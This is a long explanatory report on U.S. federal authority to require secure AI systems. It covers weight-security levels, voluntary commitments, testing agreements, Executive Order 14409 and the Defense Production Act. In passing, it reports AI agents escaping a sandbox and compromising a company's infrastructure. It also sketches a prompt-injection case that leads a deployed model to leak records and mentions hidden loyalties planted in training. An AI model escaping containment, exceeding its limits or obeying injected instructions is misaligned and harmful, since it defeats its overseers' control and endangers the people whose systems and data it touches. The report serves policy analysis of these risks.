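# Federal authority to require secure AI systems in the United States: current law and proposed powers

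## What it takes to require a secure AI system

No general U.S. statute lets a federal agency order the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model to meet a security standard. The federal government does have older powers over defense production, exports, its own purchasing, consumer protection and particular industries. Congress wrote most of them to address other problems, and each applies to some AI companies for some purposes. Presidents have filled part of the gap with executive orders and voluntary agreements, and Congress is considering proposals for new powers.

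The debate mostly concerns frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time. A security requirement is a legal duty on either a developer, which trains a model and holds the resulting files, or a deployer, which uses a model in its own product or operations. It includes a standard to meet, a way to check compliance and a penalty for failing.

### Three meanings of AI security

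People use "AI security" for three different jobs, and a law that does one of them may do nothing for the other two.

One requirement is to protect the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, from theft. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) compares the reported training costs of GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, $78 million and nearly $200 million, with a running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A thief pays only the running cost and escapes the developer's monitoring and usage rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, though RAND counts at least one leak of a model that was among the best of its time. The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence of safety, because many of the national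 security experts RAND interviewed said that the public never learns of most top-tier state attacks. The duty to protect the weights falls on the developer, except where a customer runs the model on its own machines and so has a copy to guard.

A second job is to make a deployed system resist attack. If a company connects a model to its email and customer records, an attacker who never touches the model's weights could still get it to forward the records by sending a message with hidden instructions. The developer can train the model to resist such messages, but the deployer decides which databases and passwords the model can reach, so both have to act. Industry guidance already divides the work this way. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) covers only the companies that develop, train and distribute models.

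The third job is to stop the model itself from doing damage, whether a user directs it to or it exceeds its limits while pursuing a task. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda drawn from interviews with more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts, treats AI agents that act against the systems they run on as a separate security problem. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a sandbox, a closed test environment, and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026) lists Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute among the others that disclosed serious containment failures that summer. Even perfect security for the model's weights would not prevent such failures. The developer has to act first because it sets the model's limits in training and runs the riskiest tests,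 but a deployer that gives an agent wide permissions shares the responsibility.

The label "security" also matters politically. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes federal policy as moving from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, towards AI security, such as protecting AI from cyberattack. A power that officials describe as a "security" power may therefore leave out the third job.

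### How federal power reaches a private company

A federal agency can impose a duty only if an act of Congress gives it the power to do so, however serious the problem. This power is called statutory authority. Sometimes the act spells out the duty itself. More often, Congress sets a goal and some limits and delegates the details to an agency.

The agency can then write a rule, which binds everyone in a class. Agencies usually make such rules through notice and comment, publishing a proposal and taking public responses before the final version (Congressional Research Service, 2011). This process is slow, but some statutes also let an agency bind one named company by an individual order. On August 26, 2022, for instance, the Commerce Department sent the chip company Nvidia a letter that required a licence, effective immediately, for exports of certain chips to China and Russia.

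The government can also, as a customer, write security terms into its contracts. It can do this without finding that a company has done anything wrong, but a company that does not want the government's money can decline the terms.

An executive order is a written directive from the President, usually addressed to agencies. It has legal effect only if it rests on the President's own constitutional powers or on a delegation from Congress (Richards, 2021, *Executive Orders*). The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to seize the country's steel mills to head off a strike. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote that the President's power "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself". It found that no statute authorised the seizure and held that the order could not stand. By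 the same reasoning, concern about AI does not by itself give the President power over a developer's servers.

Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, told the Commerce Department to make developers of powerful models report on their training and on how they protected their model weights. Its authority came from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that includes a power to collect information from industry. President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, without needing a vote in Congress. Executive Order 14409 on frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary scheme and disclaims any mandatory licence. Even if a statute appears to authorize a requirement, courts have doctrines for reading broad, old language narrowly.

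### Four questions and one developer

Four questions distinguish useful powers from those that only sound useful: whom the power binds, what the government can demand under it, how the government checks compliance, and what penalty a company faces if it fails to comply.

People get the second question wrong most often. Under Executive Order 14110, the government could demand information about a developer's security measures, but a company with very poor security would have complied if it reported that honestly. Reporting requirements are useful, but they don't oblige developers to secure their systems.

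It helps to ask these questions about one imaginary developer that trains its models in the United States, keeps the weights on its own servers, serves users worldwide over the internet and sells nothing to the government. It runs its own chatbot, so it is also a deployer and is responsible for all three security jobs. Several of the older powers are hard to apply to it. Contract conditions don't apply at all, because it has no government contracts. Export law applies less obviously to this developer, whose foreign customers send questions and receive text, than to a company that ships chips or files abroad. A federal power comes close to a general security requirement if it can make this developer secure its weights, and is only a partial tool otherwise, however severe its penalties.

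### What a security standard looks like

In 2024, RAND made the best-known attempt to define "secure" for model weights. It defined five categories of attacker by resources and skill, then five cumulative security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to hold against the matching category.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
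| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Weights on servers only, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Copy-resistant software for using the weights, an insider threat programme, two independent security layers |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
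| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

To decide which defences belonged at each security level, RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-in. It consulted experts on how feasible each attack was for each category of attacker, on a scale of 1 to 5. RAND first placed defences against each attack at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for it, then adjusted the lists in further rounds with the experts.

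SL4's hardware limit on outgoing data shows how concrete a security requirement can be. Frontier model weights run to terabytes, while a chatbot's answers are small. If the only link out of the storage system carries one megabit per second, a one-terabyte file would take about three months to leave, even if the thief had every password. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits were incredibly useful, while others thought they were ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work.

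That dispute was typical of the upper levels. The 32 experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but their views on SL4 and SL5 ranged from believing that SL3 measures would stop anybody to believing that no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. RAND also said that its benchmarks were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and that SL5 was not yet achievable. If an agency had copied SL5 into a rule in 2024, no company could have complied.

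Several groups have since built on the levels. The most ambitious effort is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft from March 2026 by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) at the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants frontier developers to be able to reach the top level by 2028 or 2029. The draft assumes an attacker with about 1,000 experts working for years and a budget of up to $1 billion. To defend against such an attacker, it calls for a network with no outside connections. Inside that network are "weight enclaves", each confined to a single facility, with a physical cap on the data that can leave. The draft is written as additions to NIST SP 800-53, a long-established federal catalogue of security controls, which makes it much closer than RAND's tables to something an auditor could use.

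The draft also faces a legal problem, because a private company cannot vet its staff the way an intelligence agency does. Thiergart and colleagues say that adequate vetting may require classified contracts, information sharing with the government or new statutory authority. At the highest level of security, the law may therefore have to give developers powers they lack as well as impose a duty on them.

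Other work extends what the levels protect. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes corresponding levels for protection against tampering, such as a hidden loyalty planted in a model during training. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) does the same for research know-how, which is harder to protect because a brief conversation can reveal it. All of this work mainly concerns the first of the three jobs. No comparable set of levels has the same standing for deployed systems or for models that misbehave.

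Developers choose their own security targets. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which quotes the standard, Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard covered attacks by criminal groups, corporate spies, the company's own employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It did not cover states that devise new attacks for a chosen target. This level of protection is roughly RAND's SL3. Some other developers have made no public security commitments, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

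The levels specify reasonably well what to demand, at least for weights. How to check compliance is less settled. Gekker and colleagues rank protocols for auditing AI companies seventh among the most important tasks remaining. Several of them work for Irregular, a firm that sells such assessments, but the gap they describe is real, because without an agreed test an agency would struggle to prove that a developer had fallen short. The law must determine who is bound and the penalties for failing to comply.

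### The 2024 verdict on existing powers

LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale et al., July 2024) is the widest survey of what the government could do under the statutes it already has. In short, it found that existing powers could not support a full regime to track and license AI chips and the creation and release of frontier models.

The survey rated five powers as particularly promising: the Defense Production Act, export controls, emergency powers over foreign transactions, conditions on federal funding, and the Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection powers. Further down, it listed foreign investment review, the Atomic Energy Act, copyright and antitrust law, the statutes on biological and chemical weapons, and a presidential power over communications equipment that dates from 1934 and has never been used. The list was deliberately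 overinclusive, and the survey did not estimate how likely any of these uses would be to survive in court.

Licensing is also broader than security, so the "no" on licensing does not settle whether the government can require security. A government that lacks the power to license every frontier model might still be able to make some developers guard their weights.

Tech Policy Press' *A Roadmap for Regulating High-Risk AI Under Existing US Law* identifies more than 80 steps the executive could take without Congress. Its lead example is a set of duties on federal contractors, which would not affect a developer that sells nothing to the government. Massey (2025), in *AI Foundation Models and National Security*, finds that the president has broad powers over foreign investment and exports, but that these powers don't cover openly published models, because a free download involves no transaction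 to block.

Events in 2025 and 2026 have tested the survey's verdict. The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110, the survey's main example of an old power already applied to frontier models, lost its basis when the order was revoked. In May 2026, while the White House was considering a review system for new models, Ball and Frazier (2026) examined the Defense Production Act and the emergency statutes in *Kicking the Tires* and concluded that the President lacked authority to make such a review compulsory. Yet by July the Congressional Research Service had reported that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. In August the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy institute, argued that the President was running the functional equivalent of a licensing regime without explicit authority from Congress.

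This looks like the regime that, according to the survey, existing law could not support, but a company's compliance with a demand is poor evidence that the demand was lawful. The company may comply because it fears the next demand or wants the government's goodwill.

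## Voluntary commitments and review agreements

A voluntary commitment is a promise a company makes about its conduct when no law requires it to. No agency can enforce the promise merely because the company made it, and the company can usually withdraw it without anyone's consent. A company that misleads customers about its security may still be liable under consumer protection law, but only for the deception.

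Federal officials have relied on such promises since 2023. The table puts the four questions to the main arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | What the company offers | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 16 companies | Eight promises, including one to protect unreleased weights | Nobody | None |
| Commerce Department testing agreements, 2024 and 2026 | Five developers | Models for testing | Government testers, who examine the model | None announced |
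| Framework under Executive Order 14409, 2026 | Developers that choose to join | Early access to models with advanced cyber capabilities | A group of agencies, including the National Security Agency | None in the order |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Six companies | Internal controls and outside audits | The company's own team, board and hired auditor | None |

The hypothetical developer that sells nothing to the government could join all four arrangements, which makes them broader than many of the older statutes, but no law requires it to join any of them.

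### The 2023 commitments

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments with the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out the commitment on model weights, which was to invest in cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders. Signers would give access only to staff who needed it for their jobs, run a programme to detect insider threats, and keep unreleased weights in "an appropriately secure environment".

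These are sensible measures, but the White House let each company decide how much was enough. The insider programme only had to match the protection a company already gave its most valuable trade secrets, so a company that protected those poorly could meet the commitment with a weak programme. The White House also didn't specify which attackers the defences had to stop, whereas RAND bases its security levels on this.

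The July text covered only models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and the others then on the market. For the companies that signed in September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model, so the commitments also applied to developers well behind the frontier. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. President Trump's repeal of the Biden order on AI did not cancel them, so they formally remain in effect.

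*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signers on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the eight commitments. Three indicators concerned model weights: cybersecurity practices, an insider threat programme and limits on staff access. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by December 31, 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

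The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Weight security had the lowest average of the eight commitments, though the paper gives two figures for it, 17% and 23%. The figures differ only because the table of scores shows Palantir, a data analytics company, meeting all three indicators, while the text lists it among 11 companies that met none. Among the leading developers, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each met two indicators, Google and Amazon each met one, and Meta met none.

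These figures measure what companies disclosed, which may differ a lot from how well they guarded their weights. Signers had promised to publish reports on their models' capabilities and risks, but not on their defences, which a company may have good reasons to keep secret. Some companies that scored zero also largely do not develop models, so they have little to guard. A fairer figure for frontier developers is the average for the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. Calculated from the same table, that average is 44%, which is still low. At least one company had published evidence for each of the three measures, so the others could probably have disclosed something without helping a thief.

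Wang and colleagues put much of the blame on the design of the commitments, since the White House set up no way to monitor whether companies kept them, which left companies to judge their own compliance. Salesforce, for example, took credit for a programme that rewards outsiders for reporting security flaws, but did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems.

Companies' own safety policies have similar problems. After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve companies published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* assessed them against 65 criteria and found many commitments too vague for outsiders to tell whether the company had kept them.

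Precise commitments are easier to check, but a company can still withdraw them. Anthropic's safety framework once included the sentence "In the security context, we will delete model weights", a last resort if the company could not protect them well enough. According to *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes to developers' safety frameworks, Anthropic later removed that sentence. The company had announced that it was dropping hard unilateral commitments in general, but did not mention this one.

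Competition may explain some of these retreats. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which rates AI governance arrangements on six dimensions, fails voluntary commitments by frontier developers on four. It argues that when one company weakens its standards, its rivals have a market incentive to follow, because safety costs money. The grades are the authors' judgments, and Anthropic's deletion does not prove that competition was the cause. Still, a legal duty would apply to a company's rivals too.

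### Testing agreements with CAISI

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests AI models by agreement with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in August 2024, when the office was called the U.S. AI Safety Institute. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the two earlier agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

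CAISI can test models before and after public release. Developers may also supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. A public model refuses many dangerous requests, so testing it partly measures how well it refuses. Testing a version without the safeguards comes closer to showing what someone could do after stealing the weights or getting around the refusals.

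As announced, the agreements give CAISI access to models but no right to inspect a developer's servers. CAISI can therefore learn how much damage a stolen model might do, but it can learn much less about how likely a theft is.

The agreements also didn't give CAISI a veto. In May, the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reported that officials were not blocking releases, though their reviews could affect how and when models reached the public. The public may learn little about those reviews, because the administration reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its model assessments (De Mooy, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, 2026).

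### Executive Order 14409 and its unpublished framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The Federal Register text cites the Constitution and the laws of the United States as its authority, but no particular statute. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up a review system for models with advanced cyber capabilities.

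The system starts with a classified benchmark that tests what a model can do in cyber operations. The agencies set a threshold on the benchmark, and a model that passes it becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Department of War's signals intelligence agency, decides whether a model meets this definition after consulting other officials.

A developer that chooses to take part goes through three steps:

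- It asks the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model.
- If so, it gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
- It works with the government to choose the trusted partners that will get early access, partly so that they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, though press accounts often say they come before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the model may then stay with those partners, so a developer that follows every step could wait well over 30 days before its public launch.

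Section 3 mentions cybersecurity and insider risk only as conditions on the government's access, to protect the developer's model while officials have it. The section sets no standard for how the developer guards its own copy of the weights, so a company with weak security could complete the whole process. Elsewhere in the order, Trump called for binding operational directives, but these apply to federal agencies' systems.

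Section 3(c) states that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This prevents agencies from citing section 3 as the basis for a licence, but it doesn't forbid them to restrict a model under another law, and section 5 expressly preserves their existing powers. Section 5 also states that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer could not sue simply because officials had ignored section 3(c).

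The White House's AI model evaluation framework was due by August 1. On August 4, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies went to Washington to review a draft, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The administration reportedly finished the framework early that month, but the White House decided not to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

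Keeping the benchmark secret is arguably reasonable, because the tests could show attackers what to look for, but the rules could still be public. De Mooy points out that the government has long published the thresholds for export controls, such as the key lengths that bring encryption products under the controls, while keeping its assessment methods classified. Under the AI framework, a developer may not know before training whether its model will qualify. The government also has not published how it chose the roughly 100 organisations that have early access to reviewed models.

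### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, 2026, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after Trump's preferred term for AI. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. The White House has since listed Musk's company as SpaceX.

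The accord is very short. It runs to two pages, one of them for signatures, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of its wording. The signers agreed to four layers of control:

- **Internal controls** monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
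- **An internal team** checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An independent external auditor or evaluator** makes its own assessment of the controls.
- **An independent committee of the board** receives reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and external auditors.

Public companies control their financial reporting in a similar way, but their outside auditors apply standards that the companies did not write, and the Securities and Exchange Commission can penalise false reports. The accord provides neither an outside standard nor a regulator, though its signers agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices.

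The accord followed that summer's containment failures, and its layers mainly address such failures and dangerous capabilities. They include no promise to protect model weights, so a signer could keep every promise in the accord and still have its best model stolen.

The accord contains no penalty. Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding" and that companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The signers accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

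It isn't clear who would enforce the accord either, as Gold and Talcott noted before its release (*Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, 2026). *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Trump planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety. On October 4, he announced a task force to be led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). The task force can press the signers to act, but its creation gave neither official new legal powers over them.

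The accord originally had no deadlines. The White House announced some on December 3, after a meeting with the task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have in place minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim to" have its independent board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

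The accord's dates make it easier to check than the 2023 commitments. But the auditors may start work a month before the standards exist, and each company will write its own standards. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan notes. Under the accord, they report their findings to the company's board, so outsiders may never see them. A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026).

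### Has voluntary review become licensing?

A licensing system forbids an activity until an official permits it. No federal statute requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model, so the argument is about whether developers can, in practice, release a frontier model without government approval.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, argues that AI companies can't, in practice, release models without federal permission. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access.

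On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. The company said it had done so at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news". On July 8, the news site Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, which followed the next day.

Conner accepts that none of these steps alone amounts to licensing, but he argues that together they let the President decide what standards models must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use them. In his account, OpenAI agreed to the request because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. He also worries about favouritism, since a president could secretly hold back one company's model while letting a competitor release its own.

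A developer can legally refuse a review, which is the best argument against calling this licensing. De Mooy, who criticises the framework's secrecy, writes that the government has no statutory authority to make companies hand over their models under it. The only compulsory step in Conner's account was the export order, for which the Commerce Department relied on a separate power. The department issued that order before the framework was finished, so the order cannot have been a punishment for refusing to join.

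Developers also cooperated before the government had issued any such order. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to government testing in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI did so a month before the export order. They may have wanted the government's expertise, or to be able to tell customers that their models had passed a security review.

The restrictions were also short. By De Mooy's count, Anthropic's models were unavailable for nineteen days and OpenAI's limited release lasted two weeks. She considers security review before release reasonable in principle, and Conner concedes that the government's action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

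These points show that the framework is not a licensing system by itself, but they don't account for OpenAI's delay. The company had planned an open launch and changed its plans because the government asked. If OpenAI believed that refusing could lead to an export order, the request worked much like a licence condition. That belief would have been reasonable two weeks after the action against Anthropic, but there is no direct evidence that it was why OpenAI agreed. Two cases in one summer show that the government has leverage over releases, but not that every developer now needs permission.

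A clearer test would be how the government responds if a developer releases a covered model without offering it for review. Doing nothing would suggest that the system is voluntary. But outsiders might not know that the model was covered, because the threshold is classified. De Mooy proposes that the government publish the types of capability that trigger a review, give written reasons for its decisions and allow appeals. She would also set a maximum review period, after which the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a defined legal power. Of these changes, the deadline would do the most to distinguish a review from a licence, because the government could no longer stop a release simply by delaying its decision.

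Even a de facto licence would improve security only if the government made security a condition of release. It seems to have done so at least once, when, according to Forlini, it worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the company made Mythos and Fable available again. This is the closest any of these arrangements has come to a security requirement, but it came from negotiations backed by an export order, and the government published no standard that another developer could follow. De Mooy suggests that the government would have to invoke the Defense Production Act to compel developers to take part in the framework.

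## The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the President direct industry towards military production. Congress has since let four of the Act's seven titles lapse, but has widened the definition of "national defense" several times. The definition now includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, so keeping a frontier model away from a foreign spy agency would probably qualify. The Act's powers differ in what they allow the President to order.

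### Section 705 and the reporting duty

Section 705 lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" when it is necessary or appropriate to enforce or administer the Act. It also covers inspections of a company's records, premises and property. The President has delegated this power to the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security has mostly used it to survey particular industries. According to Bullock and colleagues, the bureau last surveyed the AI sector in 1994. It still surveys other industries. In November 2026, the bureau and the Department of War announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers on barriers to 3D printing in defence production (notice carried by Newsroom America).

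Executive Order 14110 turned this survey power into a continuing duty on AI developers. It applied to any company that was developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", the order's term for a powerful general-purpose model that could pose a serious security risk. The company had to report:

- how it was training the model, and how it protected the training from interference
- who owned and held the model's weights, and what measures protected them
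- how the model had performed in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm.

The department was already requiring reports by January 29, 2024, before it had published any rule. It proposed one that September. The rule would have applied to companies that planned, within the next six months, to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to companies that planned to acquire a computing cluster with fast internal connections and a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations per second. At 10²⁰ operations per second, a cluster would take about 12 days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

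Companies would have notified the bureau every quarter. The bureau would then have sent them questions on the order's three subjects, with 30 days to answer. The threshold measured only the size of the training run, so the quality of a developer's security would not have affected whether it had to answer.

President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, before the department had made the rule final. Three days later, he ordered agencies to review what they had done under the rescinded order and to suspend or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy. Because the proposed rule was not binding, developers no longer had a standing duty to report. But Trump's orders did not amend section 705, and a later president could use it again without asking Congress if the Act was still in force.

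It is uncertain whether a court would accept that. Critics of the 2023 order argued that the Act concerned production, not restriction, and that AI was not a national emergency. Bullock and colleagues found both arguments legally dubious because the text of section 705 is so broad. They took more seriously the objection that the order departed from past practice. Earlier surveys had recorded the state of an industry at one moment, whereas the order required reports indefinitely. In 1992, President George H.W. Bush had objected even to ordinary peacetime surveys as an intrusion on business owners and workers. No developer had sued by July 2024, and the order's later revocation removed the reason to sue.

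### Why a power to ask is not a power to set standards

A developer with very poor security can comply with section 705 by disclosing it, and the structure of the Act suggests that the government cannot use the section to require better security. Section 705 helps the government enforce or administer the rest of the Act. Congress expressly gave the President power to command companies in Title I, and attached conditions to it. Those conditions would mean little if officials could create a security standard by asking about security. For the same reason, section 705 is a weak basis for compulsory testing. Executive Order 14110 required companies to report their test results, but the power to collect results does not clearly include the power to require tests.

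Reporting can still change behaviour. Developers would learn from a questionnaire based on RAND's security levels what officials considered adequate, and few would want to admit every year that they fell short. Officials could also use the answers to decide which companies to buy from or press for improvements. The Act generally requires the government to keep the information confidential. This stops thieves from using the reports to find weaknesses, but it also limits the pressure on developers, because customers and investors would not learn of bad answers.

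The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) puts the maximum fine for refusing to answer at $10,000, roughly 0.01% of the reported cost of training GPT-4. A criminal conviction would hurt a large company more than the fine would.

### Title I: priorities and allocations

Title I contains the Act's powers to compel companies. Under the priorities power, the government can require a company to accept a contract and perform it before its other work. Agencies rate these contracts either "DO", which takes priority over unrated orders, or "DX", which takes priority over both DO and unrated orders. A rated order might require an AI developer to serve the government's requests first when computing capacity is short.

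Agencies use this power regularly, including for software and IT services (Rozenshtein, 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*). During the COVID-19 pandemic, they used it to speed up production of masks, ventilators and vaccine supplies.

Unlike an ordinary contract, a rated order would bind even a developer that did not want the government's business. It could also include security terms, so an agency ordering access to a model might require the copy serving it to run on isolated servers. But the developer would still hold other copies with identical weights, and stealing any one of them would be enough to obtain the model. To protect the model, the order would have to govern how the developer stored copies unrelated to the government's purchase, which goes far beyond requiring the developer to fill the government's order first.

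The allocations power looks more promising on paper. It lets the President divide up goods and services for national defense "upon such conditions" as the President considers necessary or appropriate. During the Korean War, the government used it to divide aluminium, copper and other materials between military and civilian production.

Sources disagree about when the government last used Title I's broader powers. Bullock and colleagues say it has not done so since the end of the Cold War. Rozenshtein says the Trump and Biden administrations both used them to redirect medical supplies during the pandemic. The Congressional Research Service supports Rozenshtein on the main point, since it lists the allocation of scarce medical supplies among the Federal Emergency Management Agency's uses of the Act. The modern precedents concern getting goods to people who needed them, and offer little guidance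 on regulating how a company guards its property.

The government could use allocation orders for AI chips to impose security requirements. Bullock and colleagues describe a scheme in which the government would allocate scarce chips only to companies that met its licensing requirements. It might also order companies that didn't meet them to prioritize work other than potentially dangerous models. The licensing requirements could include protecting model weights. The idea has some support in guidance from the interagency committee on the Act, which states that the Title I powers can be used to protect against cyberattacks.

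Bullock and colleagues call this an unprecedentedly aggressive use of Title I and consider it unlikely. The Act also requires the President to find that a material is scarce and critical before controlling its general distribution in the civilian market. Advanced chips might pass that test in a shortage. Model weights fit it poorly, because a developer can copy them at almost no cost and the danger is that too many people will have them. A chip condition would also have little effect on a developer that already owned enough chips, at least until it needed more.

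### The threat against Anthropic

The most serious recent dispute over Title I was about removing restrictions on an AI model. The Pentagon had agreed to a contract with Anthropic that barred the use of its Claude models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January 2026, however, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all the Pentagon's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On February 24, he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to use the Act if the company did not accept the Pentagon's terms by that Friday.

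The legal argument was about whether the government can compel a company to supply a product that it does not make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, has documented that the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security think it can. Baker disagrees because, he argues, Congress would have had to say so clearly. The Commerce Department's regulations partly support him. They let a company reject a rated order for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform, unless the department directs otherwise.

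The answer also depends on what counts as a different product. Rozenshtein separates two demands that the Pentagon might have made:

- **Claude without the contractual limits.** The government could say that this was the same model, with the same weights, on different terms. Anthropic could reply that the limits were part of the service and that it sold no version without them. Rozenshtein thinks that the wording of the allocations power arguably favours the government, while Charlie Bullock of LawAI said that neither side had a "slam dunk".
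- **A retrained Claude with its built-in safeguards removed.** This looks much more like a new product. The government could point out that the Act's definition of services includes developing a critical technology item, but it would then face the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorisation for very large powers. Forced retraining would also raise an unsettled free speech question, if a developer's training choices count as expression.

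The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a procedural statute that courts use to fill gaps in the law. In one case, a magistrate judge in New York refused to compel Apple because Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. The Defense Production Act expressly grants powers to compel companies, so the government would start from a stronger position against an AI developer.

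A security order would raise the same argument with different facts. If the government were already buying a model, it could plausibly argue that protecting the weights better would not change the product, since the model would still give the same answers. That makes added security easier to defend than retraining. An order for a model that ran only on an isolated network would be harder to defend, because the developer had probably never offered such a service. If the government were not buying anything, it would have no order to attach security terms to.

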